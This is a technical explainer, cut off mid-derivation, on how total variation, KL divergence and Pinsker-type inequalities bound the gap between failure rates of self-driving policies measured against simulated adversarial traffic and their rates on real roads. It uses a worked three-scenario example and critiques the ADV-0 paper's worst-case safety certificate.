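# Bounding real-world risk from simulated adversarial tests: total-variation and Pinsker bounds on the sim-to-real gap

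## What does a failure rate measured in simulation leave unknown?

Developers of self-driving cars and robots test them in simulators, which are computer models of the surroundings where the systems will operate. These tests usually produce a failure rate, the share of simulated runs that end in a collision or some other failure. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between this rate and the system's failure rate in deployment. Probability theory can bound that gap by comparing the distribution of situations in the simulator with the distribution in the real world. A limit on the distance between the two distributions also limits how far apart the failure rates can be. The mathematics is short, but it is much harder to determine whether its conditions hold for a given simulator, especially when developers fill the simulator with deliberately hostile traffic, as many now do.

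### One driving policy, three kinds of traffic

A self-driving car on a two-lane road follows a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses steering, throttle and brakes from its sensor readings. The developer keeps this rule fixed during testing. A *scenario* is everything outside the tested car that chance decides in one test: the road layout, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of other road users. Engineers often use the word more loosely. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it as a sequence of traffic scenes over time, which can include the tested car's own movements. The narrower sense suits a probability argument better because the scenario in such an argument must not depend on the policy. If other drivers react to the tested car, the scenario includes the rule for how they react, and the paths they take are part of the result.

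Suppose only three scenarios exist: a second car in the neighbouring lane stays there, merges with a comfortable gap, or cuts in sharply. The policy's choices are slightly random, so each scenario ends in a collision in some fraction of runs. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| The second car | P_prior | P_adv | P_real | Collisions per simulated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
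| merges with a comfortable gap | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cuts in sharply | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

P_prior is the distribution of the *prior*, the simulator's model of ordinary traffic, which developers usually learn from recorded driving. P_adv is the distribution of the *adversary*, a program that makes the traffic as hard for the policy as it can. P_real is the distribution the car will meet on the road. Nobody can write P_real down, so the column above is invented for the example. A developer can only sample from P_real, by driving.

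The failure rate R(P) is the probability that the policy fails when scenarios come from P. To get it, multiply each scenario's share by its collision rate and add up:

R(P_prior) = 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0049

R(P_adv) = 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.083

R(P_real) = 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.009

The same policy has a failure rate of 0.49%, 8.3% or 0.9%, depending on the traffic. Chen, Mahboob and Weng set up the problem for robots in much the same way in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*. They have a fixed policy, a real distribution that is hard to sample, and a family of simulated distributions that are easy to sample. Failure is a yes-or-no score, and they want to estimate its average.

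Someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. A collision clearly does, but it is harder to say whether a car drove correctly if it ran a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses that case to argue against a yes-or-no notion of correctness. It starts from a continuous safety measure, such as the smallest time to collision during a run, and estimates the probability that the measure falls below a threshold under standard traffic conditions. Once someone chooses the threshold, that probability is a failure rate like the three above.

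A developer who runs 10,000 adversarial tests of the example policy will see about 830 collisions, and in 95% of such samples the estimated collision rate will be within roughly half a percentage point of 8.3%. More runs can make this sampling error as small as the developer wants, but they don't narrow the gap between 8.3% and 0.9%.

Simulated rates are also per run, while road statistics are per mile, so comparing them requires knowing how often each kind of encounter occurs. If the example car met a neighbouring car in this way once every ten miles, a rate of 0.9% would mean 900 collisions per million miles, which is far too many for a real vehicle.

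### Why developers test against an adversary

Actual deployment shows how rare serious failures can be. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused a serious injury or worse. That is one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles, and about three crashes with a serious injury or worse in the whole record. These are the company's own figures, but an outside count gives a rate of similar size for a different class of crash. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. Deaths are rarer still. NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths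 per 100 million vehicle miles for all US traffic in 2025 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*).

Road testing alone is impractical for events this rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that demonstrating reliability on injuries and deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Simulated miles are cheaper, but a faithful simulator of ordinary traffic has the same problem, because nearly all of its driving is uneventful too. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) makes the general point that when an event is rare enough, most of the available data contain almost no information about it. If a policy fails once in a million ordinary scenarios, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a million simulated runs will contain no failure.

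An adversary makes rare, dangerous scenarios common in testing. In the running example, it raises the share of sharp cut-ins from 1% to 20%, and collisions per run rise seventeenfold. ADV-0, the method of *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), does this with realistic traffic. A generator trained on recorded driving proposes several future paths for a nearby vehicle. A scoring routine uses the tested policy's recent trajectories to estimate how badly the policy would fare against each path, and the program then picks one at random, favouring the more damaging ones. Further training makes the generator itself more likely to propose damaging paths. In the ideal case, the adversary multiplies the prior's probability for each scenario by a factor that grows with the harm to the policy, so a harmful scenario can be common in tests and still be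 recognisable as traffic.

A failure rate measured in simulation depends as much on the adversary as on the policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* reports collision rates for one driving agent, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), in nine kinds of traffic. When the other cars repeat their recorded movements, the agent collides in 16.8% of scenes. It collides in 40.7% against ADV-0, 69.6% against a hand-written attack, and 13.9% against a learned adversary called GOOSE, which is lower than with no adversary at all. None of these rates can be assumed to hold on the road. Even the 16.8% is unreliable, because the recorded cars do not brake or swerve in response to the agent, which was not there when they were recorded.

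*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collision rate of 89%, averaged over eight traffic situations and three simple controllers. Each controller's input is four numbers, one of which flags a vehicle in front. Ruan and colleagues also generated a hundred left-turn cases against Autopilot, the CARLA simulator's built-in driver, and replayed them on seven driving systems. Autopilot collided in 11% of the cases and one of the simple controllers in 88%. The average over the seven systems was 49%, and it fell to 38% when a rival adversary was used. The paper also warns that many adversaries use accelerations or timings that cause crashes the tested car could not avoid. Such crashes raise R(P_adv) but don't show how well the car drives.

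Adversarial tests are still useful for finding faults, and their failure rates can rank policies that have all faced the same test. The benchmark paper *Fail2Drive* (2026) takes roughly the right position. It describes systematic stress-testing in simulation as a prerequisite for comparing how well policies generalise, but explicitly makes no claim that its results transfer to deployment. An adversarial failure rate is also not necessarily pessimistic. GOOSE produced a lower failure rate than plain replay, and an adversary that has learned only to cut in will miss a policy's weakness in handling cyclists.

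### A wrong mix of scenarios, or a wrong outcome within one

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is easier than the real world gives false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road never show up. A simulator with faults gives false alarms, and engineers spend time on defects the car does not have. Either error can have two different causes.

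One unknown is whether the simulator's mix of scenarios matches the road's. In the table above, every collision rate is correct, and the simulator's only mistake is to make sharp cut-ins half as common as they are on the road. As a result, the failure rate is 0.49% in simulation but 0.9% on the road. Liu and Feng consider this kind of error especially hard to avoid for dangerous behaviour, because when a behaviour has a probability near one in a million, an absolute error that looks negligible can still matter. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also lists distributional bias among the faults of existing safety-critical simulation, along with biases in how simulated drivers behave and how their vehicles move.

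The other cause is a wrong outcome within a scenario. Suppose the mix is right, so that P_real equals P_prior, but real tyres grip less well than simulated ones and a sharp cut-in ends in a collision 60% of the time instead of 40%. The deployed car then fails at a rate of 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0069, against 0.0049 in simulation. Differences in sensing can also change outcomes. Practitioners from several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that simulators reproduce reflections, materials, lighting and shadows badly or only at great cost, and that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unfit for testing perception. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared a small physical car, which drove through indoor courses with a camera and a laser scanner, with its digital twin. Both purely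 simulated testing and a set-up that put the physical car in a virtual environment simplified important parts of the real car's dynamics and sensing. Mixing real and virtual elements made perception more realistic.

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six components, which correspond fairly well to the two causes. Errors in the scenario and the actors mostly distort the mix of situations, while errors in perception, localization, actuation and the control hardware distort the outcome in a given situation. Researchers seldom measure both kinds of error. Only 61 of the 235 studies report metrics from more than one of the families that cover sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

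A distance between P_prior and P_real compares only scenario probabilities. In the tyre example these are identical, so the distance is zero, but the failure rates still differ by 0.2 percentage points. A bound based on this distance therefore accounts only for a wrong mix of scenarios, and anyone relying on it has to assume that each scenario ends on the road as it does in the simulator. Comparing whole trajectories avoids this assumption. A trajectory is a complete record of a run, including what the tested car did and what happened to it. Bad tyres change the distribution of trajectories, so they affect the distance. However, trajectories depend on the policy, so the comparison needs real driving by the tested car and has to be repeated whenever the developer changes the policy.

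### Total variation, KL divergence and support

*Total variation* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same scenario. With a short list of scenarios, one can compute it as half the sum of the absolute differences. For the adversary and the prior in the running example:

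TV(P_adv, P_prior) = ½ (0.40 + 0.21 + 0.19) = 0.40

The prior and the adversary differ most on the event "the second car stays in its lane", which has probability 0.90 under the prior and 0.50 under the adversary. The total variation distance between the real road and the prior is ½ (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.02.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) works with ratios instead of differences. KL(P‖Q) is the average, over scenarios drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the same pair:

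KL(P_adv‖P_prior) = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.09) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.01) ≈ 0.67 nats

Most of that total comes from the sharp cut-in, which the adversary has made twenty times as likely. KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of its arguments matters. Averaging over the prior instead gives KL(P_prior‖P_adv) ≈ 0.39 nats. Designers of adversaries like KL divergence because it lets them limit how far an adversary can move from the prior. ADV-0 formulates the problem so that its adversary must stay within a *trust region*, the set of distributions whose KL divergence from the prior is at most some radius ρ. The example adversary would be admissible with ρ = 0.7, but with ρ = 0.5 it would have to stay closer to the prior. A limit on KL divergence also implies a limit on TV, by Pinsker's inequality.

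The *support* of a distribution is the set of scenarios it can produce. P_prior, P_adv and P_real in the table all have the same support, namely all three scenarios. A cruder simulator might be fitted to recordings that happened to contain no sharp cut-in. Suppose its distribution Q is 0.91 for staying, 0.09 for merging and 0 for cutting in. The total variation between Q and the real road (0.88, 0.10, 0.02) is only ½ (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.03. But KL(P_real‖Q) is infinite, because its third term, 0.02 ln(0.02/0), divides by zero. It would be infinite even if sharp cut-ins happened once in a billion encounters. KL(Q‖P_real) is only about 0.02 nats, because the missing scenario has zero weight in an average over Q.

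The crude simulator would give a failure rate of 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.09%, a tenth of the true 0.9%. An adversary that only reweights Q cannot correct this, because events with zero probability under Q still have zero probability after reweighting. Real events outside the support of Q must be handled separately.

### What a certificate is, and when it is vacuous

A *certificate* is a stated upper limit on the real failure rate, or on some other cost, together with the assumptions and the confidence under which it holds. For the example policy, it might state with 95% confidence that the car collides in at most 3% of its encounters on the road, provided that P_real lies within a total variation of 0.02 of P_prior and that each encounter ends as it would in the simulator. The confidence level accounts only for the random error from sampling a finite number of simulated runs. If real traffic lies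 further away than 0.02, or the tyres are worse than the simulated ones, the 95% confidence no longer applies to the road. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* gives this general type of guarantee for expected reward, and assumes that real traffic lies within the trust region of the prior.

An upper bound is *vacuous* if it is at least as high as the largest value the quantity can take. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so if a tester measured a 70% collision rate against a harsh adversary and had to add 40 percentage points for the difference between simulation and real traffic, the resulting limit of 110% would hold for any car. Similarly, a guaranteed minimum reward is vacuous if it is no higher than the worst possible score. Limits a little under 1 are not vacuous, but they are not much more useful. A regulator deciding whether to allow a car on public roads would learn very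 little from a proof that it collides in fewer than half of its encounters with merging traffic.

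## How does a distance between distributions become a limit on real failures?

Suppose for a moment that the tested policy makes no random choices. Each scenario then either ends in failure or does not, so "the policy fails" is an event, and R(P) is the probability that P gives to it. No event's probability can differ between two distributions by more than their total variation, so

R(P_real) ≤ R(P_sim) + TV(P_real, P_sim)

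Here P_sim is the distribution the developer tested the policy on, whether ordinary or adversarial. The bound can be applied without knowing how the policy works or fails.

The argument changes little if the policy makes random choices. Let r(s) be the policy's failure rate in scenario s. The gap R(P_real) − R(P_sim) is the sum of (P_real(s) − P_sim(s)) × r(s) over all scenarios. Scenarios that are rarer on the road than in the simulator contribute zero or less, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. In the remaining scenarios r(s) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the sum either. The sum is now the total amount by which P_real exceeds P_sim in those scenarios. This is the total variation distance, so the gap is at most that distance.

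In the running example, merges and sharp cut-ins are each one percentage point more common on the road than under the prior. The true gap in failure rates is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0041. The bound replaces the collision rates 0.01 and 0.40 with 1, which gives 0.02. Adding this to the failure rate under the prior, 0.0049, limits the real failure rate to 0.0249, compared with a true rate of 0.009.

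Another way to see this is to pair every real encounter with a simulated one. Total variation equals the smallest possible share of pairs that differ, a fact used in *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on disordered magnets. With a total variation of 0.02, 98% of the pairs can be the same scenario, and the policy is equally likely to fail on both sides of such a pair. Only the other 2% can produce a gap, and at worst the policy fails in all of their real encounters and none of their simulated ones.

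The gap between the two failure rates can be as large as the total variation. Suppose a policy collides whenever the second car leaves its lane, and never otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.10 under the prior and 0.12 on the road, so the gap is 0.02, which equals the total variation. Someone who knows only a failure rate and a total variation cannot rule out such a policy, so a tighter limit requires more information, such as how rare the failures are.

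### Costs, and outcomes that differ

The argument also works for costs. If every run costs between 0 and C, the average cost in scenario s replaces r(s), and C replaces 1 in the derivation. The average real cost is then at most the average simulated cost plus C × TV. With repair bills of up to $50,000 and a total variation of 0.02, C × TV is $1,000 per encounter. A score that runs from −M to M has a range of 2M, which is why the factor 2M appears in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which transfers driving policies from a simulator to a real vehicle. If a cost has no upper limit, total variation gives no bound, because a very rare scenario could be arbitrarily expensive.

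Definitions of total variation can differ by a factor of two between papers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines a distance, called both L¹ and total variation, that is twice the total variation used here and so runs from 0 to 2. The survey uses this distance to state a 2007 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues about classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. The error on the new data is at most the error on the old data, plus the distance, plus the average disagreement between the correct answers in the two settings. The derivation above shows that half the L¹ distance is enough for the bound to hold.

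In driving, the last term of that theorem corresponds directly to the difference in outcomes within a scenario. For the poorly gripping tyres described earlier, this difference averages 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.002. A developer who can put an upper limit on this average can add that limit to the bound.

Some papers measure the distance at each time step instead of over a whole scenario, which makes the penalty much larger. *Sim2Real-AD* bounds the loss in total reward by 2 × R_max × TV / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest magnitude of the reward in one step and γ is the factor that discounts each later step. The total reward always lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the distance per step is below 1 − γ. With the common choice γ = 0.99, the total variation between simulated and real sensor readings would have to be below 0.01.

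### Pinsker's inequality

The training objective for ADV-0's traffic generator is the expected harm to the policy minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original traffic model. The developer can therefore compute the probability of any generated path under both models, and the average log-ratio over a sample of generated paths estimates the divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts the result into total variation:

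TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

Canonne's proof in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (2022) begins with distributions that have only two outcomes. If one outcome has probability p under P and q under Q, the total variation is |p − q|. The KL divergence is zero when q equals p. As q moves away from p, with p fixed, the divergence grows at a rate of |q − p| / (q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, this rate is at least 4|q − p|, and integrating from p to q gives a divergence of at least 2(p − q)². Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes.

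Any other pair of distributions can be reduced to two outcomes by recording only whether the event on which their probabilities differ most happened. This leaves the total variation unchanged, as Koolen (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, and it cannot increase the KL divergence, because discarding detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. The two-outcome result therefore holds for every pair of distributions.

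For the example adversary, KL(P_adv‖P_prior) is 0.67 nats, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation at 0.58. The true total variation is 0.40. Because total variation is symmetric, the tester can also apply the inequality to KL(P_prior‖P_adv), which is 0.39 nats and gives a tighter bound of 0.44.

A developer who can compute both probabilities doesn't need Pinsker's inequality for this pair. An identity in Canonne's note gives the total variation as the average, over scenarios drawn from the adversary, of 1 − P_prior/P_adv, counting negative values as zero. In the example this is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.40. The averaged quantity always lies between 0 and 1, so a few thousand samples estimate it well. Pinsker's inequality is useful when only the divergence is known, for instance when a paper reports nothing else or an assumption is stated as a trust region.

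KL divergence is also useful because it adds up over independent parts. A traffic scenario has many parts, such as speeds, gaps, weather and the behaviour of each driver. If these are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of their probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *De Finetti-Style Results for Wishart Matrices* (2021) gives a version in which one of the two distributions may have dependent parts. Each part then contributes its average divergence given the parts before it.

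Total variation does not add up so neatly. The sum of the separate distances is always a valid upper limit on the combined distance, but often a poor one. Suppose a scenario has 100 independent details, each with a total variation of 0.01 between simulator and road. The sum is 1, the largest value total variation can take, so the limit is useless. If each detail is a nearly even choice, with probability 49.5% in the simulator and 50.5% on the road, the divergence is only 0.0002 nats per detail and 0.02 in total. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit of 0.10, close to the true value of about 0.08. For k such details with a distance of ε each, *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) bounds the combined distance by ε√(2k), whereas adding the distances gives kε.

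The result is different if each of the 100 details is a hazard that the simulator never produces but that occurs on the road 1% of the time. Each separate distance is again 0.01, but the combined total variation is 0.63, the probability that a real scenario contains at least one of the hazards. So the separate distances do not determine the combined one. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that for n parts, any estimate based only on the separate distances must in the worst case leave a gap of order √n between its upper and lower limits. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) adds that both extremes occur, up to constant factors, even when all the parts are identical.

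### Large divergences

Total variation cannot exceed 1, but Pinsker's limit reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 2 nats and keeps growing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, from 1978, avoids this:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q)))

One proof uses the overlap between the distributions, which is the sum over all scenarios of √(P(s) × Q(s)). The square of this overlap is at least exp(−KL) and at most 1 − TV², which gives the inequality TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)).

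Koolen also derives the tightest upper limit on total variation that follows from the KL divergence alone. It has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically. The table compares the three limits.

| KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
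| 3 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For small divergences, Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight, and the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is larger by a factor of about √2. Above about 1.6 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is the smaller of the two. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the same threshold. A tester can compute both limits and use the smaller.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality helps safety testing only a little. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, it allows a total variation of 0.93, and adding that to any simulated failure rate above 7% again gives a bound over 100%. Canonne recommends the inequality mainly for proving how many observations are needed to tell two distributions apart. The interesting cases there have a total variation close to 1, while a useful safety certificate needs one close to 0.

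### From the adversary to the road in two steps

A developer who has tested against an adversary needs TV(P_adv, P_real), but cannot compute it because P_real is unknown. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through the prior is never shorter than the direct route:

TV(P_adv, P_real) ≤ TV(P_adv, P_prior) + TV(P_prior, P_real)

In the example, the direct distance is 0.38 and the detour through the prior is 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. The detour adds only 0.04 here, and it separates a distance the developer can compute from one that requires real-world evidence. The developer built both the adversary and the prior, so they can compute the distance between them. That distance must be computed for the scenarios actually used in the tests, after any step that picks the worst of several proposals. The distance from the prior to the road depends on the world outside the simulator,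 so simulation alone cannot measure it.

Each KL divergence must be converted to a total variation distance before the two are added, because KL divergences do not obey the triangle inequality. For example, if three coins land heads with probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.14 nats and that of the second from the third is 0.09, but the divergence of the first from the third is 0.51, more than twice the sum of the other two.

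A trust region limits the distance from the prior to the real distribution in the same way. If KL(P_real‖P_prior) is at most ρ, Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(ρ/2). In the running example the divergence is about 0.0046 nats, so a radius of 0.005 would be a correct assumption and would give a limit of 0.05. Even a modest-sounding radius of 0.5 would allow a distance of 0.50. To get the true distance of 0.02 from Pinsker's inequality, the developer would have to justify a radius of 0.0008.

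### Sampling error and a complete certificate

So far we have treated R(P_sim) as known exactly, but a developer only observes k failures in n runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses the exact binomial limit, which is the largest failure rate q for which k or fewer failures in n runs would still have a probability of at least δ. With δ = 0.05, the true simulated rate lies at or below this limit in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole test. The calculation assumes only that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever the robot and however complex the simulator.

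If none of the n simulated runs fail, the upper limit on the simulated failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/n) at confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/n, so 10,000 runs without a failure give a limit of 0.03%. If k runs fail, a developer can take the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistics software provides. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the equivalent distribution for the probability that a run is safe, Beta(n − k, k + 1).

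Vincent and colleagues also show how to allow for a difference between simulation and reality. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, adding α to the binomial limit preserves the confidence level. They leave the choice of α to the user and concede that it may be hard to specify. A bound on total variation is one way to justify a value. They tested the correction on a simulated four-legged robot, using simulations with different amounts of noise in its starting position in place of reality. Whenever the shift stayed within α, the limit held at least as often as the confidence level required.

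The table shows the calculation for the example car. A developer runs it 10,000 times in ordinary simulated traffic and sees 49 collisions, then 10,000 times against the adversary and sees 830. The last column is for a developer who knows only the divergence between adversary and prior, 0.67 nats, and assumes a trust region of radius 0.005 for the road.

| | Ordinary traffic | Adversary, TV known | Adversary, only KL known |
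|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 10,000 runs | 49 | 830 | 830 |
| Binomial limit, 95% confidence | 0.63% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Adversary to prior | none | 40% | 58% |
| Prior to road | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Limit on the real failure rate | 2.63% | 50.8% | 71.8% |

All three limits are correct, since the true rate is 0.9%. The limit from ordinary traffic could support a certificate that, with 95% confidence, the car collides in at most 2.63% of its encounters, provided that the distribution of encounters on the road is within a total variation of 0.02 of the prior and that encounters end as they do in simulation. The adversarial limits are too high to be useful, and most of their size doesn't depend on how the car drives. Even a policy with no collisions in all 10,000 adversarial runs would get a limit of 42%.

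Even infinitely many runs in ordinary traffic would lower the limit only from 2.63% to 2.49%. Without the allowance for the difference between simulation and road, the limit would be the binomial 0.63%, which is below the true rate of 0.9%. If the developer repeated the ordinary test many times, the binomial limit would reach 0.9% in fewer than one repetition in a thousand, despite its nominal confidence of 95%.

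### What the certificate assumes

The policy on the road must be the same one that was tested. A software update after the tests changes r(s), so the old counts no longer guarantee anything about the new version. The adversary must also stay fixed while the developer counts failures. ADV-0 keeps retraining its adversary as the policy improves, which is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the runs made during retraining come from different distributions.

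The limit also needs a correction when a developer chooses among policies. If a developer tests ten policies and deploys the one with the lowest limit, that limit may be low by luck. Vincent and colleagues show that ten separate 95% limits can leave only 60% confidence in the chosen policy's limit. To keep 95% confidence overall, each limit must hold with about 99.5% confidence.

The simulator's definition of failure must also cover everything the road record counts as a failure. If the simulator counts only collisions and the road record also includes cars that stop dead in traffic, the bound does not apply to the road record. The simulator's definition can be broader than the one used on the road. A simulated test that counts every contact, however light, still gives a valid upper limit on serious crashes, because every serious crash is also a contact.

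The binomial limit assumes independent scenarios, and a thousand runs made by replaying ten recorded junctions a hundred times each are not a thousand independent scenarios. If the policy's failures cluster at certain junctions, the limit will be too low. The random draw for each run therefore has to include the junction.

The most important assumption is the limit on the distance between the prior and the distribution on the road. If that limit is itself a statistical estimate, its chance of being wrong must be added to the certificate's other chance of error, so two statements at 97.5% confidence give a certificate at 95%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which uses total variation to bound how far a model's prediction sets fall short of their promised reliability on new data, describes total variation as impractical to estimate without the two probability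 densities. Occasionally, a limit can be derived from a system's engineering. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a policy on a simplified model of a machine and derives a limit on the total variation per step from how closely a low-level controller follows the policy's commands. This limit covers errors in the machine's own motion, but not the behaviour of other drivers.

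Finally, P_real must not drift. A limit that was correct for one city in summer may fail in winter, and other drivers may learn to cut in more often once they notice that driverless cars always yield. For prediction sets, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes correcting for drift by giving less weight to calibration data that lie further from current conditions. A failure certificate can be corrected more simply, using the triangle inequality. If the developer can show that P_real has moved by a total variation distance of at most 0.01 since the original comparison, the limit rises by one percentage point, from 2.63% to 3.63%.

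## What does a published certificate for adversarially trained driving policies prove?

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the paper that introduced ADV-0, contains a theorem titled "Worst-case safety certificate". The theorem bounds a policy's cost in the simulator's ordinary traffic by its cost against the adversary plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the adversary and the traffic prior. The paper states this as a guarantee about real traffic, but the policy's cost on the road may differ from its cost in the simulator. The proof uses total variation, Pinsker's inequality and a trust region, as the previous section did, but compares traffic step by step rather than over whole scenarios. With the paper's own settings, the penalty is far larger than any cost the policy could incur.

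### How ADV-0 trains the policy and the adversary

ADV-0 takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of nine-second recordings of city traffic, and runs them in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that advances ten steps per second. In each scene the adversary controls one vehicle. The traffic generator generates 32 candidate paths for that vehicle, and the scoring routine estimates the driving policy's reward against each one from up to five of the policy's recent drives in the same scene.

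The adversary learns from pairs of these paths. If two paths are more than 2 metres apart and their estimated rewards differ by more than 5 points, training makes the more harmful path more likely relative to the other. Language model developers use the same technique, preference learning, to fine-tune models on judgements about which of two answers is better. The training loss has the same effect as the KL penalty in the previous section, with the frozen original generator as the prior. The penalty discourages large divergences from that generator but does not cap them, so the adversary's actual divergence has to be measured after training.

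The policy then trains against the updated adversary, and the two keep alternating. The paper proves that this alternation converges to an equilibrium in an idealised version of the game. The certificate doesn't depend on that result, because it is meant to hold for any fixed policy and any adversary, however well the training went.

### The simulation lemma

The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that bounds the error in a policy's predicted reward when the prediction comes from an imperfect model. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Koller (1999), with later versions by Kearns and Singh (2002), Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), and Kakade and colleagues (2003). It arose in research on exploration, where an agent learns a model of its surroundings from limited experience and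 has to know how far to trust plans made with that model.

To see how the lemma works, imagine a drive that begins in real traffic and switches to adversarial traffic after t steps. With t = 0 the whole drive is adversarial, and as t grows the drive becomes entirely real. Delaying the switch by one step changes only the traffic at that step. Adding up all these small changes gives the whole difference between the two kinds of traffic:

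J(real) − J(adv) = Σ γ^(t+1) × average of [V(next state after a real step) − V(next state after an adversarial step)]

J is the policy's expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. V is the policy's expected remaining reward from a given state if traffic is adversarial from then on. The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and each average is over the states the policy reaches in real traffic. The equation is Lemma B.4 in the ADV-0 paper, which adapts it from Luo and colleagues (2018). It is exact, so it adds no slack to the bound.

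The looseness comes from bounding the brackets. A mismatch can occur at any step and affect every later step, so the length of the drive enters the bound twice. In the version given by Wagenmaker and colleagues, a drive has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the total variation between simulated and real next states is at most ε at every step. The policy that is best in simulation then earns at most 2H²ε less in reality than the best real policy. For the 90 steps of an ADV-0 scene, this guarantee is vacuous once ε exceeds 1/180 (about 0.0056). Simulators of physical tasks can easily have a larger ε. When Wagenmaker and colleagues had a robot arm push a puck, the policy trained in simulation failed all six real trials. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the lemma for discounted rewards, where 1/(1 − γ) replaces H and is also squared.

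A cleverer proof could not remove this dependence if new errors can arise at every step. Suppose simulation and reality part ways with probability ε at each step, and that the drive is lost once they have. After t steps, the probability that they have parted is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. If each step can cost up to 1, the expected discounted costs can differ by as much as

γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

For small ε this is close to γε/(1 − γ)², the usual quadratic term. For larger ε it levels off, because a drive can only be lost once. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the difference can reach 50, half of the largest possible total of 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves a bound that is tight, including its constants, and also grows less than proportionally with the error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*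 (2026) cites that result and concludes that improvements have to come from how a simulator is trained, because there is little room left to tighten the analysis of the gap.

### From the lemma to the certificate

In ADV-0's setting, the only random part of the traffic is the path the generator produces. This path, the current state and the policy's action together determine the next state. Lemma B.5 therefore bounds each bracket by the total variation between the two path generators, multiplied by 2V_max, the width of V's possible range. If every reward is at most R_max in absolute value, V_max is R_max/(1 − γ). Summing over the discounted steps multiplies the bound by another γ/(1 − γ).

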